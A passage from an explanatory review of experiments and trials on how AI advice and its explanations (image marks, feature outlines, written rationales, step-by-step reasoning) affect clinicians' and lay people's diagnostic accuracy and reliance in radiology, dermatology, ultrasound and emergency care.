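| Accuracy when the AI was right | No AI | Odds of a correct answer 1.84 times as high |
| Confidence when the AI was right | No AI | 0.15 points higher |
| Reading time when the AI was right | No AI | 1.8 seconds shorter, not statistically significant |
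| Rated usefulness | AI without marks | 0.12 points higher |

If a reader gets 80% of scans right without AI, the odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.84 gives 7.4 to 1, or 88% accuracy. Some or all of this large improvement could come from the AI's answer rather than the marks, and it applies only to the 40 scans on which the AI was right. Gaining 8 percentage points on those scans would mean about three more correct answers, so the reader would do worse overall with AI only if their accuracy on the other 10 scans fell by more than 30 points.

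Usefulness is the only one of the four results in the table that isolates the effect of the marks, and it is a matter of opinion. Gaube and colleagues do report one effect on behavior: marked advice reduced under-reliance. This finding makes sense only as a comparison with unmarked advice, because a reader with no AI has no advice to reject, and it is the best evidence in the trial that the marks themselves had an effect. Marked advice helped most on difficult scans that showed bleeding, where a reader might otherwise overlook a small bright area.

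Persuasion alone could still account for this, so a hospital would want to know how marks affect both kinds of mistake.

In a separate study of head CTs, emergency department clinicians used qER, software that lists the abnormalities it finds and shows the relevant slices of the scan with an overlay (Novak, 2026). With its help, they too caught more critical abnormalities, about as many as radiologists did, but also reported more abnormalities that weren't there. The study doesn't separate the effect of the overlay from that of the list.

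The marks in the head CT trial did not clearly speed up reading, with a plausible range from 3.8 seconds saved to 0.2 seconds lost. Yesil suggests that checking the marks used up whatever time they might have saved. But for a clinician in a hurry, an explanation that takes no extra time is still better than the slow bar charts and paragraphs in the student-dropout experiment.

### Does rejecting good advice cost more?

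The trial's main conclusion is that under-reliance on the AI harmed diagnoses more than over-reliance did, although most warnings about medical AI concern over-reliance. This result depends partly on how often the AI was right.

Readers had to answer yes or no, so every wrong answer they gave with AI either contradicted correct advice (under-reliance) or matched incorrect advice (over-reliance). A reader who never looks at the AI and gets 15% of scans wrong, regardless of whether the AI is right, would make 15 mistakes in 100 scans. If the AI is right 80% of the time, 12 of those mistakes would count as under-reliance and 3 as over-reliance, although the AI had no influence on her.

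A reader who uses the AI might reject 10% of its correct answers and accept 30% of its wrong ones, which would make her fairly gullible.

| AI's accuracy | Mistakes from rejecting correct advice, per 100 scans | Mistakes from accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 15 |
| 80% | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 1.5 |

If the AI is 80% accurate, a clinician who is three times as likely to err when it is wrong as when it is right will still make more errors from under-reliance than from over-reliance. If its accuracy were below 75%, she would make more errors from over-reliance. The researchers' choice of 80% therefore made their conclusion more likely.

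The conclusion could still hold for hospitals. Many would refuse to buy software that was wrong on one scan in five, and if readers kept the same habits, a more accurate model would shift the balance further toward under-reliance. But people who work with a model that is right 95% of the time will probably reject its advice less often and check it less carefully.

Gaube and colleagues also found that under-reliance was associated with high uncertainty. Difficult scans make readers uncertain and cause mistakes with or without an AI, so some of the under-reliance may just reflect how difficult the scans were.

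The two mistakes also affect the patient differently. A reader who misses a bleed on her own and then dismisses a correct alert leaves the patient no worse off than without the software, but one who would have found the bleed and accepts a wrong "no bleeding" makes a new mistake because of it. I think a hospital deciding whether to install a tool should worry more about the second mistake, while one that already has an accurate tool has more to gain by reducing the first. The trial is well suited to separating the two because its participants also read every scan without AI.

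Other studies support the finding that clinicians give AI too little weight. *Calibrating Reliance* tested more than 300 medical professionals on six diagnostic tasks, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. They answered before seeing the AI's advice. Rejecting good advice was more common and more damaging than following bad advice, and AI raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

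In an experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated its answer as more independent of their own than it was, although the same shadow on an image can lead both to the same wrong answer. The researchers concluded that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to have the radiologist use the AI.

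Mammography provides the clearest evidence on the other side. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

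| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At those rates, an inexperienced radiologist would make about 10 mistakes on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions and about 6 on the 28 with right ones. The wrong suggestions would account for most of her mistakes even though the AI was right 70% of the time.

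The order of the cases probably encouraged this trust, and the task may have too. A reader who doubts that a patient has bleeding can look for blood. A suggested BI-RADS rating is harder to check because it is a judgment about the whole image, and neighboring ratings can both seem defensible. Which mistake does more harm may therefore depend on how easily readers can check the advice, as well as on how often it is right.

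### Estimating a fetus's age from ultrasound

Some explanations mark part of an image without giving the reader anything definite to confirm. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested one such explanation with nine sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, and one obstetric registrar. The participants estimated how far along a pregnancy was by looking at the image. Staff usually measure the fetus instead, so the task was related to their work but unfamiliar.

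The model compared parts of each image with parts of its training images. Its explanation used images and heatmaps to show these matches, on the principle that a fetus is probably 30 weeks old if it looks like other 30-week fetuses. Nicolson and colleagues chose this design because it gives more detail than an ordinary heatmap.

Each clinician judged 65 images alone, 65 with the model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. Their average error fell from 23.5 days alone to 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with both. The further drop with explanations wasn't statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it because the explanations always came last.

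The clinicians differed widely, which the average doesn't show. Some were less accurate with explanations than with the estimate alone. One agreed with the model on about 32 of the 65 images before seeing explanations and on 64 with them. Another's agreement fell from 63 images to 45. Two agreed with the model on every image in both stages. With ten clinicians, some variation in accuracy must be due to chance, but changes in agreement as large as these probably aren't.

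Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit from explanations. But clinicians who said afterward that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones whose errors had fallen. In the intensive care experiments, doctors' ratings of explanations had no clear relation to how much the AI influenced their doses. Both results can be right, because influence is different from accuracy. A hospital could let sonographers switch explanations off, but results from ten people are weak evidence that they would choose well.

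Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians trusted the model less because its explanations didn't match how they judge fetal age. Each clinician used about eight different image features during the test. A matching patch of ultrasound doesn't show which feature made the two images alike, so the clinician has to decide that herself. She can't confirm that a fetus is 30 weeks old by looking at one spot, the way she might confirm a bleed.

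Under-reliance was the larger problem here too. With explanations, clinicians failed to rely on the model when its estimate was better than their own more than twice as often as they relied on it when its estimate was worse. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so a clinician who copied every estimate would have done better than the group did with explanations. Yet after the study, the clinicians were less comfortable using such software in their own work than before.

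### Marked scans in daily use

Radiologists who use marked head CTs at work have complaints that would be hard to reproduce in a reading experiment. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a US network. Their software placed an overlay on scans with suspected bleeding.

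| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 10.8% |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |

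Distrusting an alarm can be reasonable even if the software is usually right, so the last two rows may not show the severe under-reliance they appear to. Almost none of these radiologists said they trusted the AI when it disagreed with them, which is the only time it can correct them. But suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the software marks 45 of those and 95 of the other 950. It classifies 90% of the scans correctly, yet about two thirds of its alarms are false, so a radiologist who sees no blood at the marked spot has good reason to trust her own reading.

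Ideally, the overlay would let her dismiss those 95 scans quickly. The respondents said calcium, patient movement and streaks in the image often set off false alarms, and some wanted the software to mark locations more precisely. Several said it mostly found obvious bleeds. About 31% said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, so even an alarm that a radiologist rejects can take up her attention.

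Seven radiologists also wrote that the AI's output was sometimes late or missing when they needed it. A mark that appears after a radiologist has signed her report can't help her read the scan, but it leaves a record that the software's finding differed from hers. One respondent feared that such a record could "frame" them, and 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI.

These are opinions from one network about one product, and the survey didn't measure whether diagnoses improved. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a larger test in practice. One medical center used AI on 9,954 head CTs in 2021, but its radiologists didn't become significantly more accurate or issue reports significantly faster.

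Singapore General Hospital is more positive about its tool, iScreen, which it says analyzes head CTs within minutes and has shortened reporting times (Yap, 2026, *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans*). This is compatible with the trial's finding that marks don't speed up reading, because most of the wait for a report may come before anyone opens the scan. Three of the surveyed radiologists suggested using the AI to move suspected bleeds to the front of the queue. That would require only the AI's prediction, since marks would matter only once a radiologist opened the scan.

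## Explanations in skin diagnosis

Dermatologists often tell a harmless mole from a skin cancer by looking for features such as an irregular border or black dots near the edge. An explanation can therefore name the feature a model found and outline it, while a heatmap shows only the location. However, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, and the most common image-based method among them was Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps.

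### Explanations based on dermatologists' criteria

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to build an AI that gives dermatologists the kind of reasons they give each other. The team asked 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 magnified images of melanomas and nevi, the ordinary moles that can look like melanomas. The dermatologists knew each diagnosis and explained it by choosing features from a list and outlining where each one appeared.

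The researchers then trained a model to detect these features. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, such as gray patterns or thick branching lines. The explanation names a feature, outlines it in white and shows how strong the evidence is. The outlines come from Grad-CAM, which usually colors the image. The dermatologists who advised on the design rejected the colors because they covered the lesion, so doctors would have had to keep switching back to the plain image.

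This is close to the kind of model Rudin recommended, because the named features are the model's actual grounds for its diagnosis.

In 2022, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, each judged 15 images. Almost all did so three times, at least two weeks apart: first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation.

| | Alone | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis with explanation |
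|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis made clinicians significantly more accurate. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy by another 0.9 percentage points, but this increase could easily be due to chance. With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

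Persuasion alone could account for the 0.9-point gain in accuracy. Clinicians agreed with the AI in another 2.4% of cases when they saw explanations, and the AI was right about 81% of the time. If clinicians had switched to the AI's answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would have risen by about 1.5 points.

When the AI explained its diagnoses, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the AI's rose by 18%, compared with seeing the AI's diagnoses alone. They trusted its melanoma diagnoses somewhat more when its reasons matched the ones they had given. But such a match is hard to achieve, because dermatologists often give different reasons from one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in reasons averaged 0.27 between the AI and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians.

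The labels for strong and weak evidence had no visible effect on trust. Clinicians rated their trust in the AI at an average of 6.95 out of 10 when the label was strong and 6.96 when it was weak. This suggests that the certainty scores critical-care clinicians ask for may not affect trust either, although a number might work better than a phrase.

The scoring may have missed one benefit of explanations. Clinicians could choose "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)", and the researchers counted both nevus answers as the same diagnosis. If an explanation persuaded a dermatologist to excise a mole that she still thought was a nevus, her score didn't change, even if the mole was a melanoma and removing it would have saved the patient's life.

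### The eye-tracking study

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations again with a better model. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 images, half of them melanomas. They first judged the images with only the AI's diagnosis and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an explanation added.

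The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation, a statistically significant difference. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. For a dermatologist judging 16 images, a gain of 2.8 percentage points means less than half an additional image diagnosed correctly.

The researchers tracked the eyes of 51 of the dermatologists by webcam and those of the other 25 with a dedicated device. The webcam group gained 3.2 points and the device group 2.3. The device group's gain was not statistically significant, but a gain of that size would have been hard to detect with only 25 people.

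As a measure of cognitive load, or mental effort, the researchers counted fixations.

| Average number of fixations per image | AI's diagnosis alone | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made more eye fixations when they disagreed with the AI, with or without an explanation, which suggests they were working harder on those images. They also made more fixations when the AI gave an explanation, but this increase is harder to interpret because an explanation adds more to look at on the screen. More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, probably because they knew where to look.

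The average fixation lasted 0.31 seconds, so by these counts the explanation added roughly a second of looking per image. That is very little compared with the time needed to read the bar charts and paragraphs in the student-dropout experiment, and a clinician in a hurry could probably spare it. But the dermatologists had already judged these images once, which may have made them quicker the second time.

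### Why the two results differ

Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons why explanations raised accuracy significantly in 2025 but not in the earlier study. Dermatologists had fewer distractions because they no longer rated their confidence and trust after each image. The model was more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% compared with 81% before. The new display also showed only the explanation the model was most confident about, which made the display simpler and the explanation more likely to be right.

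The last reason may be weaker than it sounds. According to the 2025 paper, the earlier display included every explanation, even those with low confidence. But according to the 2024 paper, it showed a low-confidence feature only when the model had found nothing stronger.

Even if explanations only persuaded dermatologists to agree with the AI, they would look more useful with a better model. In the diagnoses with usable eye tracking, dermatologists disagreed with the AI 109 times out of 753 without explanations and 95 times with them. At the new model's accuracy, that much extra agreement would by itself raise dermatologists' accuracy by about 1.4 points, half of the actual gain. The other half may have come from explanations helping dermatologists tell right advice from wrong, although this estimate leaves out more than a third of the diagnoses.

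The difference between the two gains, 0.9 and 2.8 points, could also easily be due to chance, judging by the published p-values, even though only one gain was statistically significant. Together, the studies are consistent with explanations adding a point or two to dermatologists' accuracy.

Even that may overstate the benefit of explanations, because the dermatologists always saw them last, on images they had already judged. They could have improved at the task, or at working with this AI, without remembering any of the images. The researchers' point that doctors are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before therefore doesn't rule out a practice effect. Neither study had a group that repeated the task with the AI's diagnosis alone, which would have shown how much people improve with repetition alone.

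### Lay people with right and wrong advice

The dermatologists in those studies were judging images from their own field. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with very different amounts of training. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint.

The researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. They gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students, who had to name up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph of a skin condition. Everyone judged 12 images, without a patient history or a time limit. The AI was wrong on two of the 12 images shown to the public, and on two or three of those shown to the physicians and students.

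The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence
- the prediction with a heatmap
- the prediction with three similar images
- the prediction with a written rationale

As in Hou and Wang's survey, the similar cases always had the outcome the AI had predicted. A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the rationales. The researchers gave it the prediction and asked it to explain the reasons for it, even when the prediction was wrong.

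Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI, but the benefit depended entirely on whether the AI was right.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

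Written rationales helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Neither effect differed significantly from that of showing the prediction alone. But the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with rationales, which is consistent with rationales making people follow the AI more.

Rationales helped overall because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 images. At these rates, lay people would do worse with a rationale than with the prediction alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

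Lay people were also poor judges of the rationales. Three dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation. When the AI was right but the dermatologists rated its explanation as poor, lay people still gained significantly more from rationales than from heatmaps or similar images. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and its rationale was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but lay people have little reason to know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

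### Did physicians do best without an explanation?

Physicians found their task very hard. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right one 16.1% of the time. Every AI display improved their accuracy substantially.

| What physicians saw | Gain in accuracy of first diagnosis | Gain when any of three diagnoses counted |
|---|---|---|
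| Prediction only | 25.8 points | 45.0 points |
| Heatmap | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Written rationale | 17.7 | 36.9 |

News coverage has presented the first column as a finding that clinicians do best without explanations. Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) repeats the claim.

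The average gain in first diagnoses was largest with the prediction alone. But its 8.1-point lead over the written rationale, the largest difference in the column, was not statistically significant (p = 0.268 in the preprint's main text and 0.205 in an appendix). The confidence interval ranges from rationales being 21 points worse to 4 points better. The second column doesn't support the claim either, because the heatmap group gained most there. Xu and colleagues also report no significant difference in final performance when the displays are compared directly.

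Physicians in this experiment appear to have gained a lot from the AI's prediction, and there is no sign that a written rationale added anything. A hospital could reasonably leave the rationale out to save reading time, but the experiment isn't evidence that doing so would improve diagnoses.

### What expertise protects against

Wrong AI advice barely changed physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resistance to the AI's mistakes. Xu, the study's lead author, explains in the Columbia DBMI news article *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while people with less experience may treat it as part of the evidence.

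This makes sense, and a physician would be better placed than a lay person to notice that a rationale lists signs shared by several diseases. But the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it, because the physicians' accuracy was already low. Wrong advice can lower a physician's score only if she would otherwise have been right. If physicians were as accurate on the images with wrong advice as on the rest, that advice could have overturned at most about 44 correct answers, or 11 per display. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing her score.

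The physicians also seem to have rejected much of the AI's good advice. The AI was right on about 79% of images, but physicians' first diagnosis was right only about 33% of the time with its help. They often listed the correct condition second or third, which may be sensible caution when they have only a photograph. But their reluctance to accept the AI's correct answers makes it hard to credit them with catching its errors.

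Comparing physicians with medical students tests the effect of expertise better than comparing them with lay people, because the students did the same task as the physicians. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they gave no correct answer on any image that the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also about 7 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

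This measure does not separate following the AI from not knowing the answer. A physician who never looked at the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of missing every image the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. The measure also makes it almost inevitable that people counted as deferential will be less accurate without AI, which the researchers report as a finding about who is most easily misled.

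Although dermatologists know far more about skin than primary care physicians do, they still agreed with most of the AI's wrong diagnoses in the 2024 study. Some of them would have made the same mistakes alone, since a lesion that the AI misdiagnoses may also be hard for a person to diagnose. Clinicians with more experience of examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from explanations in Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study, but experience made no difference in their 2025 study, which measured it in years.

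I think expertise probably protects a clinician from giving up a diagnosis she already has good reasons for. It protects her much less when she doesn't know the answer, because she has nothing to compare the explanation with. The mammogram experiment fits this view, since wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

Written rationales may have helped physicians in a different way, by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy. This matters because a physician who doubts a diagnosis that is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

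Xu and colleagues measured how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy, using a correlation where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. For physicians, it was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written rationales, a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with rationales than with the other displays. Among lay people, however, rationales weakened the match when the AI was wrong.

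The researchers suggest that physicians are wary of language models and therefore think harder when they read a rationale. They didn't test this idea, and only about 38 physicians saw each display, so the result needs repeating.

A high correlation between confidence and accuracy also doesn't rule out overconfidence. Suppose three physicians are right 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, and their average confidence is 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation is perfect, but each physician is overconfident by 50 points. With written rationales, physicians' confidence rose by 3.5 points, slightly more than with any other display, but their accuracy rose the least.

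In the 2024 study, explanations made dermatologists more confident without making them significantly more accurate. This is a concern because a doctor who is surer of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to ask a colleague or order a biopsy.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer first, made a decision, and then reconsidered it after the researchers hid the AI's output. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for both lay people and physicians.

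The order may have affected deference, though. Among physicians with written rationales, the share who counted as fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first, the largest increase for any display. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to AI errors. That may be right, but each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so the increase amounts to three or four people. Some of them may also have counted as deferential only because they didn't know the diagnosis.

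The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The software could then give a short rationale when the two diagnoses agree, and show similar cases or conflicting features when they don't. Clinicians would get the longest explanations when they have the most reason to read them. In the alien experiments, however, deciding first slowed people down when they were under time pressure. This approach would also do little for patients when the physician and the AI make the same mistake.

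## Language-model advice in radiology and in a busy emergency department

The written rationales for skin diseases came from a language model that hadn't made the diagnosis. Hospitals can also get the diagnosis and the reasons from the same language model, but a model's explanation of its own answer can also be misleading.

### Why written reasons differ from feature scores

SHAP scores can be poor estimates, but they come from the model's behavior and must add up to its prediction. A language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, one piece at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. This process doesn't check the reasons against the calculation that produced the diagnosis.

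Suppose a model is given the case of a 65-year-old smoker with a lung mass and answers "lung cancer". If the doctor asks why, it might write that the mass has a ragged edge only because descriptions of lung cancer often mention one. The answer may have been based on the smoking history instead, and this patient's mass may have a smooth edge.

Reasons that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Developers can instead tell the model to reason step by step before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought. The steps then become part of the text that the model uses to produce its answer, so they can influence the answer, although the model may still rely on something it never writes down.

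A reason that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer can still be useful if the doctor can check it. Here the doctor can look at the edge of the mass, just as they could check the spot marked by an arrow on a head CT.

### Step-by-step reasoning or a list of diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared formats of advice from GPT-4 in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short history and one or two CT or MRI images. They had no upper time limit and typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from options. The first group had no AI. The second saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw a single diagnosis with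 step-by-step reasoning.

| What radiologists saw | Average length | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only, or nearly so | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

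The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. For the list, following the model means giving the first diagnosis listed.

Step-by-step reasoning beat the list by 9.7 points, partly because the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, while the step-by-step answer was wrong in four. In three of those seven cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Radiologists also followed a wrong answer far more often when it came first in a list.

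Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities, while a single line of reasoning gives them something to test. That is plausible, but the model wasn't wrong on the same set of cases in each format. Radiologists are more likely to accept a wrong answer in a hard case, whatever the format, so case difficulty could also account for some of the difference between formats.

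The comparison with the nearly bare diagnosis matters more for whether explanations help. Step-by-step reasoning was ahead by a statistically significant 7.2 points. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but the last column of the table doesn't support this, because radiologists who saw almost no explanation rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the full reasoning.

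The gain more likely came from cases where the model was right. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81% to 90% without it. The model also answered one more case correctly when it reasoned first, so someone who copied every answer would have gained 5 points from the change of format.

The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. First, they kept only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists were then correct 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the nearly bare diagnosis, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. But this excluded the cases in which format mattered most. Second, they analyzed all 20 cases with a statistical model that adjusted for the language model's correctness, and the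 results still favored step-by-step reasoning. A cleaner test would give every radiologist the step-by-step answer but hide the steps from half of them.

Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so their opinions wouldn't have identified the best one. All groups were less accurate than the model alone. The researchers used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 and suggest that lists may work better with more accurate models.

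At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, the step-by-step text takes about 47 seconds to read and the short version about 16. A radiologist with a puzzling scan might spend the extra half minute, but an emergency physician who gets such a text for every patient probably won't.

### True reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Checking an AI's written explanation doesn't always protect a doctor from a wrong diagnosis. *Fool Me Once?* found that written explanations led people to over-rely on an AI that read chest X-rays. Explanations full of errors hurt their performance when the AI was right, but correct explanations also misled them when the AI was wrong. If a model correctly describes a white patch in the lung but wrongly calls it pneumonia, a doctor who checks the description will find it accurate and may trust the diagnosis more.

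Radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment never faced this problem with step-by-step reasoning, because whenever the model's diagnosis was wrong, its reasoning was wrong too. That may have made the model's errors easier to notice than they would be in practice.

The reader's expertise seems to matter here as well. RT Medical, a medical imaging website, describes a 2026 study by Taehee Lee and colleagues in Seoul, in which ten readers interpreted chest images with a language model's help. When a well-written explanation accompanied a wrong diagnosis, subspecialists resisted it, while the other readers tended to accept it. Ten readers are too few to settle the matter, but Xu and colleagues reported a similar pattern for skin disease.

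### Four weeks in an emergency department

Physicians can't benefit from an explanation if they never open the software. A four-week trial tested SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in August 2026, and *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports its main results.

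Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. Yet physicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% of cases over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance.

Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026) describes the version that Rambam hospital in Haifa was using by July 2026, which may differ from the one in the trial. The system alerts doctors on their computers to patients who could deteriorate, and moves urgent cases to the top of a list. It also suggests diagnoses and treatments, advises whether a patient needs a scan, and has a chat window for questions about the patient's file.

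Some of SHAKED's alerts include a fact that a doctor can check. The developers describe a young woman whose face had become paralyzed on one side, as in a stroke. The alert included a complex dental procedure she had undergone two weeks earlier, which could have caused an infection pressing on the facial nerve. A specialist found severe gum inflammation and no stroke. The developers chose this example from many patients, but the doctors could use the fact about the dental work without knowing how the software had arrived at it.

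The developers also say that SHAKED has shortened admission by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes, but Technion UK's report gives no comparison group for those figures. The trial, which had a comparison group, found no clear reduction in either time.

### Did tired doctors stop using it?

The odds that a physician would open SHAKED fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a physician who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

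The odds ratio measures hours worked, not tiredness, so Yesil's claim that fatigue directly caused this decline is an inference. A physician six hours into a shift also has more unfinished patients, more test results to follow up and a handover to prepare. She may have learned earlier in the shift that the tool's suggestions rarely add to her own. Even an appropriate suggestion can be one she had already thought of, like the sepsis alerts that reached physicians after they had ordered treatment.

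The fall from 68% to 30% took place over four weeks, and fatigue within a shift also can't easily explain it, because physicians start each shift more rested than they finished the last one. It seems likelier that the novelty faded or that physicians concluded the tool wasn't worth opening.

Physicians' odds of using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98). Yesil suggests they saved it for complex decisions where it was most useful. They may also have had more time to open it while waiting for a scan, or found its advice on imaging better than its other advice.

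The trial tested SHAKED as a whole, not its explanations separately. The hospital's study registration, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, likewise describes a comparison between physicians who see the model's recommendations and physicians who don't. Nobody saw the recommendations without the reasons. Shorter reasons might have kept physicians using the tool for longer, or they might have made no difference if the problem was the effort of opening it.

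The unchanged length of stay is also weak evidence about the quality of the advice. If SHAKED saved 20 minutes whenever a physician used it, and physicians used it for half of their patients, the average stay of 294 minutes would fall by only 10 minutes. Emergency patients also wait for beds, blood tests and scans, and advice can do little to shorten those waits.

Trials in working emergency departments are still uncommon. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, 8 of 20 studies tested a tool in live or prospective use, and most of those were at a single center.

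### AI Consult: advice that appears when something looks wrong

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, had a similar problem with the first version of its language-model tool, AI Consult, which gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, the opposite of what happened with SHAKED. But clinicians tended not to ask for advice when a case seemed familiar, and the researchers warn that overconfident clinicians will ask too rarely.

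The original advice took up several paragraphs. Clinicians said it was too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a version that was at most one paragraph. By September, clinicians who used only one type of advice during a visit chose the short version almost seven times as often as the long one.

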